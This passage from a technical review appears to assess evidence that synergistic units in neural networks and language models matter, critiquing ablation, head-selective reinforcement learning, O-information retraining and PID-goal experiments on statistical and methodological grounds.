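Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the contrast in every model they examined. Zhang and colleagues found a similar one but do not treat it as primary evidence, because it depends on how they constructed the graphs.

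Efficiency is particularly sensitive to the size of the weights. If a link's length is 1 divided by its weight, halving all the weights halves the efficiency, even though the pattern of links is unchanged (calculated for this reference). The synergy graph could therefore be more efficient just because synergy values are larger. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't mention scaling the two graphs to the same average weight in their methods section. Modularity avoids this problem because it uses only shares of the total weight.

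These links are statistical relationships, not connections that carry signals, so removing a head with many strong synergy links does not necessarily cut off communication between other heads.

### Attacks on hubs

In networks whose links do carry traffic or signals, removing the most central nodes can be very damaging. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* examines scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. The share of nodes with $k$ links follows a power law:

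$$P(k) \sim k^{-\gamma}$$

According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, such networks withstand random failures better than randomly wired networks do, but are more vulnerable to the removal of their best-connected nodes, or hubs. A random failure rarely hits a hub, but removing a few hubs can break the network apart.

*Simulation of Robustness against Lesions of Cortical Networks* (2007) reports similar behaviour in a map of connections in the macaque brain. Removing highly connected regions lengthened the average path between the remaining regions much more than random removal did. Removing even many of the best-connected nodes had little effect in randomly wired networks or in small-world networks, which combine local clusters with a few long-range links. Removing the best-connected nodes is especially harmful only when they have many more connections than the rest.

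The heads in a layer of a standard transformer are equally central by number of connections, because they all read from the same running representation and add their output to it. But centrality differs between layers. In a model with 30 layers, a head in layer $l$ could pass information from $l-1$ earlier layers to $30-l$ later ones, so it can link $(l-1)(30-l)$ pairs of layers. That is 0 pairs in the first layer, 100 in layer 5 and 210 in layer 15 (calculated for this reference). A middle-layer head could be important because of its position alone. Comparing heads within the same layer controls for this kind of centrality as well as for depth.

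### Large outgoing weights

Units in the same layer can still differ in how strongly they affect the rest of the network. In the small networks, a large outgoing weight could raise both a neuron's synergy score and the damage from removing it.

Suppose three neurons vary independently and by the same amount, with a variance of 1. The next layer multiplies their outputs by 2, 1 and 0.5, adds them up, and also receives noise with a variance of 1. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the MMI rule gives the following results (calculated for this reference):

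| Outgoing weight | Average synergy | Typical change in the next layer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 bits | 2 |
| 1 | 0.23 bits | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 bits | 0.5 |

The neurons rank in the same order by synergy as by outgoing weight, even though the next layer only adds their outputs. Researchers would need to match neurons on the size of their outgoing weights as well as on activity, because these three are equally active but still differ in synergy.

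This explanation is less direct for attention heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded each head's vector before its output weights transformed it, so large output weights cannot make the recorded vector longer at that token. They could affect later tokens, and thus the synergy score, only through the rest of the model. But they can make removing the head more damaging, and high-synergy heads may also have unusually large output weights, depending on how training sets them. This could be checked without new recordings or ablations, because the weights are fixed and available.

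Studies that separate a hub's central position from the number of connections lost with it have reached different conclusions. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) describes a simulation of neurons that communicate by brief pulses. One lesion removed the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the most connections. One control removed the same number of neurons at random, and the other removed the same number of connections at random. After either control, the network still responded in synchrony about 25 milliseconds after a stimulus began. Removing the hubs made the response later, weaker and more spread out, so the number of lost neurons or connections could not explain the effect.

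*On the Importance of Hubs in Hopfield Complex Neuronal Networks under Attack* reports the opposite for Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recall them from incomplete versions. Removing a large hub harmed recall less than removing the same number of connections at random. According to the paper, removing the hub has a localised effect, whereas random removal spreads the loss over many neurons.

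A comparable experiment on attention heads would remove a high-synergy head in one run and, in another, weaken several low-synergy heads in the same layer until the total reduction in output weight was equal. If removing the high-synergy head still reduced performance more, neither depth nor the amount of outgoing weight would explain the difference. The difference could still come from removing one head entirely rather than weakening several, so a further run should remove a single low-synergy head with output weights of the same size.

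## Training selected units and training for synergy

Ablation shows whether a trained network relies on a unit, but not whether improving the unit would improve the network. Researchers can test this by training only some units and seeing which choice gives the best model, or by retraining a small group of units without the rest. They can also reward units during training for carrying a particular kind of information. Only this last approach changes the information itself, rather than just the units that carry it.

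### Updating half the heads of one model

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialised in mathematics. They updated only half of its attention heads, choosing those with the highest synergy–redundancy ranks, those with the lowest, or a random half. They ran each version five times and measured accuracy on MATH.

They did this with two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. The researchers used GRPO, a version that samples several solutions to a problem (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This training ran for 5,000 steps on the MATH training problems.

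Under reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half of the heads gave the highest accuracy. The effect size (Hedges' $g$) was about 1.4 relative to updating random heads and 5.0 relative to updating redundant heads. Supervised fine-tuning produced no significant differences.

Hedges' $g$ compares the gap between two groups with the spread inside them:

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

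Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the groups' average accuracies, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs, and $s$ is the within-group standard deviation of accuracy, pooled over both groups. The factor in brackets corrects for small samples and equals 0.90 for two groups of five runs. A $g$ of 1.4 therefore means that the gap between the averages was about one and a half times the typical spread between runs in the same group.

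The statistic $g$ does not show how many percentage points the model gained. A one-point gap gives a $g$ of 4.5 if runs typically vary by 0.2 points, but 0.45 if they vary by 2 points. The researchers show the accuracies only in a figure.

Five runs per group also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around 1.4 is about 0.1 to 2.7 (calculated for this reference), so the advantage over random heads could be tiny or very large. The advantage over redundant heads is much more certain.

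If the spread was similar in all three groups, training random heads outperformed training redundant heads by about 3.6 standard deviations, while training synergistic heads outperformed training random heads by only 1.4. A random half contains, on average, half of the synergistic heads, so if the benefit were proportional to their number, the random group would fall midway between the other two, 2.5 standard deviations from each. The main finding may therefore be that the most redundant heads are poor ones to train, perhaps because some of them hardly affect the output.

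### Keeping the best of six checkpoints

The researchers tested each reinforcement learning run at six points between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and reported the best score, which they picked using the same benchmark. Accuracy fluctuates by chance, so the best of six scores tends to be too high. If the fluctuations were independent and followed a bell curve, the best score would exceed the mean by 1.27 standard deviations on average.

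Selecting each run's best checkpoint would favour groups whose accuracy fluctuated more. A group that fluctuated by 1.5 points would gain 1.9 points, while one that fluctuated by 0.5 points would gain 0.6. Selection can also make runs look more alike, because the best of six scores varies only about two-thirds as much as a single score. Since $g$ divides by the spread between runs, this could inflate it by about half (all figures calculated for this reference). The real effect is probably smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other. Reporting the final checkpoint of every run, or choosing checkpoints on separate problems, would avoid the issue.

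### Other reasons why some heads train better

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not show where the synergistic heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are. If most are in the middle layers, as in the other models, the experiment has the same depth problem as the ablations, because training the middle layers may work better regardless of their synergy.

Some evidence suggests that the middle layers are the most useful to train. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that trained one layer at a time with reinforcement learning. Of the five layers it lists for each of three Qwen3 models, the best for mathematics was layer 10 in one model and layer 16 in the other two, all near the middle. The useful depth may differ in other kinds of model. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports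 that, in models that process images and text, freezing the late layers eliminated the gains from reinforcement learning, while freezing the early layers did not.

Shi and colleagues also tested a way of choosing heads that has nothing to do with synergy. They ranked heads by gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training loss responds to small changes in a head's weights. If only the heads in a set $S$ learn, and they follow the gradient in very small steps, the loss $L$ falls at the rate

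$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \lVert \nabla_{\theta_S} L \rVert^2$$

where $\theta_S$ stands for the weights of those heads. Heads with large gradients therefore reduce the loss fastest, at least at first. The table shows accuracy (%) after reinforcement learning on half the heads.

| Model and task | Before training | Top half by gradient | Random half | Bottom half by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.4 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 50.8 |
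| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 50.5 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 26.6 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 30.9 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the three groups rank in the same order as in the synergy experiment. Synergistic heads may simply have larger gradients, which researchers could check without further training. In the last row, one random half beat the supposedly best half by 1.9 points, so comparisons with random baselines need caution. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not say whether their five random runs used five different sets of heads or the same set each time.

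Heads with small gradients might also need a higher learning rate. Shi and colleagues tried a higher rate for their bottom half, and it helped in some cases, but the gap generally remained. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't report trying this for the redundant heads. A fairer comparison would update the more synergistic half of the heads within each layer, tune the learning rate for each group, and include a group chosen by gradient norm.

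### Memorising and generalising

Earlier research found that supervised fine-tuning tends to make models memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use this finding to explain the difference between the two training methods. In their account, a model can store memorised facts in any of its heads, so it doesn't matter which ones learn, whereas generalising requires integration and so benefits from training the synergistic heads. They predict a similar difference in brains, with synergistic circuits changing more during reinforcement learning than during supervised learning.

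The evidence for this account is weak. The two methods used different training data and different learning rules, so either could have caused the difference in results. The lack of a significant result under supervised fine-tuning also does little to rule out an effect, because with five runs per group, a standard test would detect a true difference of 1.4 standard deviations only about half the time (calculated for this reference). The test would almost certainly detect a difference of 5.0 standard deviations, so the large disadvantage of redundant heads does seem specific to the reinforcement learning runs. But if supervised fine-tuning hardly improved this already specialised model, the choice of heads could not have mattered much.

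Reinforcement learning does not always extend what a model can do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found true capability gains only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not out of reach. The MATH test problems resemble the MATH training problems, so higher accuracy on them shows only a limited kind of generalisation. Testing both sets of models on unfamiliar kinds of problems would be more informative.

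Riedl and Rosas suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to "unlock" them. But Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues selected heads by their synergy before training and do not report whether it changed afterwards. Accuracy could have improved while synergy rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Retraining a synergistic group of neurons

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) tested whether a synergistic group of neurons is enough to learn a task. They trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. All 20 reached at least 96% accuracy.

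They scored whole groups of neurons instead of pairs, using a measure called O-information. For a set $Z$ of $n$ variables,

$$\Omega(Z) = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z\setminus Z_j)\right]$$

where $Z\setminus Z_j$ is the set without variable $j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For three copies of a fair bit, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, so $\Omega = 1 + 3(1-1) = 1$. For two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, any two variables have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and so do all three, which gives $\Omega = 2 + 3(1-2) = -1$.

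O-information needs no redundancy rule, because its formula contains only ordinary entropies, and it works for large groups. But it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. Combining the three copies and the exclusive-or trio into one set of six variables gives an O-information of zero, the same as for six unrelated bits (calculated for this reference). Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to report the total amount of dependence as well, since lower O-information can mean either more synergy or less redundancy.

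Clauw and colleagues included the correct digit as a variable in every set, which neither Proca and colleagues nor Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did. But O-information treats all variables alike. A set made up of the digit and three neurons that form an exclusive-or trio would have an O-information of $-1$ even if the digit were unrelated to the neurons. A strongly negative value therefore does not guarantee that the neurons carry information about the digit.

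In each layer, the researchers searched for the groups of neurons with the lowest and highest O-information. They tried every group of six, then enlarged the best group one neuron at a time. The first layer was mostly redundant and the last mostly synergistic. They suggest that early neurons detect simple features shared by many digits, such as edges, while late ones specialise in distinguishing the digits.

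This depth profile differs from the one in language models, where attention heads are most synergistic in the middle layers and redundant again near the output. The two studies used different units, measures and targets, so their results may not actually conflict. But the difference does mean that neural networks are not always most synergistic in their middle layers. Earlier work by Amjad and colleagues had found redundancy in the last layers of similar image classifiers, but Clauw and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier work's reliance on pairwise measures.

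To test the importance of synergistic groups of neurons, the researchers drew on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network contains a sub-network that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from its starting weights. They reset the most synergistic group in each layer to its starting weights and trained only those neurons. They avoided plain ablation because it gives the remaining neurons inputs unlike those they received in training. Accuracy fell less than when they chose neurons at random or by either of two rankings based on each neuron's own mutual information with the digit. Both rankings did about as well as random choice.

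This is evidence that synergistic groups are worth keeping, but the reason may be that they contain few duplicates. The neurons that are most informative individually often carry the same information, so choosing them by mutual information can fill a small sub-network with duplicates. Choosing a group with low O-information avoids this, because duplicates raise O-information. The researchers did not retrain the most redundant groups, or the groups that jointly carry the most information about the digit. A comparison with the jointly informative groups would show whether synergy is useful beyond helping to choose an informative group.

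### Neurons trained to carry one kind of information

Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, made the kind of information a training goal. Each of their neurons has two classes of input. The receptive input $R$ carries the data, and the contextual input $C$ carries guidance, such as the correct label. PID divides the information in the neuron's output $Y$ according to how the two inputs determine it, and the neuron adjusts its weights to increase

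$$G = a_R U_R + a_C U_C + a_{red}\,Red + a_{syn}\,Syn + a_{res}\,H(Y|R,C)$$

The last term is the randomness in the output that neither input explains. The researchers choose the five weights to set which kinds of information training should increase or reduce. They used a redundancy measure based on shared exclusions because, unlike the MMI rule's minimum, it changes smoothly enough for this kind of training.

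| Task | Main goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise handwritten digits | Redundancy between image and label | 89.7% accuracy, against 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method |
| Encode images of eight independent bars | Unique information from the image | Nearly all 8 bits encoded |
| Store patterns and recall them | Redundancy between the pattern and the other neurons | 35 patterns per 100 neurons, against 14 in a classical Hopfield network |

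Synergy was not the main goal in any of these tasks. For digits and memory, synergy and the two unique terms each had a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for redundancy. These small weights kept neurons from becoming inactive. The researchers also built simple "error neurons", which compare an observation with a prediction. The goal for these neurons was high synergy and unique information, with low redundancy.

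In the bar task, the neurons received no reward for synergy but developed some anyway. Their unique information averaged 0.77 bits, and adding synergy brought the total to almost 1 bit. The researchers attribute the shortfall in unique information mostly to incomplete training and weak interference between neurons.

Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What should a neuron aim for?*, added a third input class, the activity of other neurons in the same layer. This expands the decomposition to 18 terms. With 100 hidden neurons, a goal chosen by intuition reached 92.8% on handwritten digits. When the researchers let a search procedure choose the weights, accuracy rose to 94.9%, similar to a network with standard training. Setting the weights to zero one by one showed that four of them were crucial:

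| Information in the neuron's output | Weight (from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Available from the image and from the label, but not from other neurons | 0.98 |
| Available from the image and from other neurons, but not from the label | −0.99 |
| Available from all three | 0.33 |
| Available only by combining the image with the label or with other neurons | −0.97 |

The last row is a form of synergy, and the search penalised it almost as heavily as the limits allowed. One likely reason is that the network receives no label during testing, so much of what a neuron learned is useless if its output depends on a combination of image and label.

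These experiments manipulate synergy more directly than any ablation does, but only synergy between the inputs to one neuron. The synergy scores measure information that several neurons jointly carry about something else. A layer of neurons with little synergy between their inputs could still have plenty of synergy among the neurons, and neither study reports how much it had. The results therefore don't contradict the ablation findings, but they do show that the most useful kind of information depends on the task and that more synergy is not always better. Makkeh and colleagues propose using neurons with four input classes to find synergy between two streams of data, which would test more closely whether synergy helps a network integrate information.

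### From detection to prediction

Riedl and Rosas sort evidence for claims about synergy into five levels: detecting it, localising it, identifying its causal effects, controlling it and predicting new results. They place the synergy maps of language models on the first two levels, the ablations on the third and the reinforcement learning experiment on the fourth. For the fifth, they offer untested conjectures.

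Their placement is reasonable for the claim that high-synergy units matter. The claim that synergy itself matters needs separate assessment, because most of the experiments manipulated units and measured synergy without manipulating it. The table gives the highest level each experiment reaches for each claim, as judged for this reference.

| Experiment | High-synergy units matter | Synergy itself matters |
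|---|---|---|
| Lesions in logic-gate networks | Causal identification | Localisation |
| Ablation and noise in language models | Causal identification | Localisation |
| Reinforcement learning on selected heads | Control, in one model | Localisation |
| Retraining synergistic groups | Causal identification | Localisation |
| Neurons with PID goals | Not tested | Control, but only of synergy between one neuron's inputs |

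One of Riedl and Rosas's conjectures suggests an experiment that could reach the higher levels for synergy itself. It concerns grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to solve new ones. They predict that the hidden layer's O-information will switch from positive to negative during that jump, and that a training penalty on synergy will delay or prevent the jump but leave memorisation intact. If O-information instead drifts smoothly along with accuracy on the training examples, the conjecture is wrong. Any added penalty might slow learning, so the experiment would also need a control group with an equally strong penalty on redundancy.
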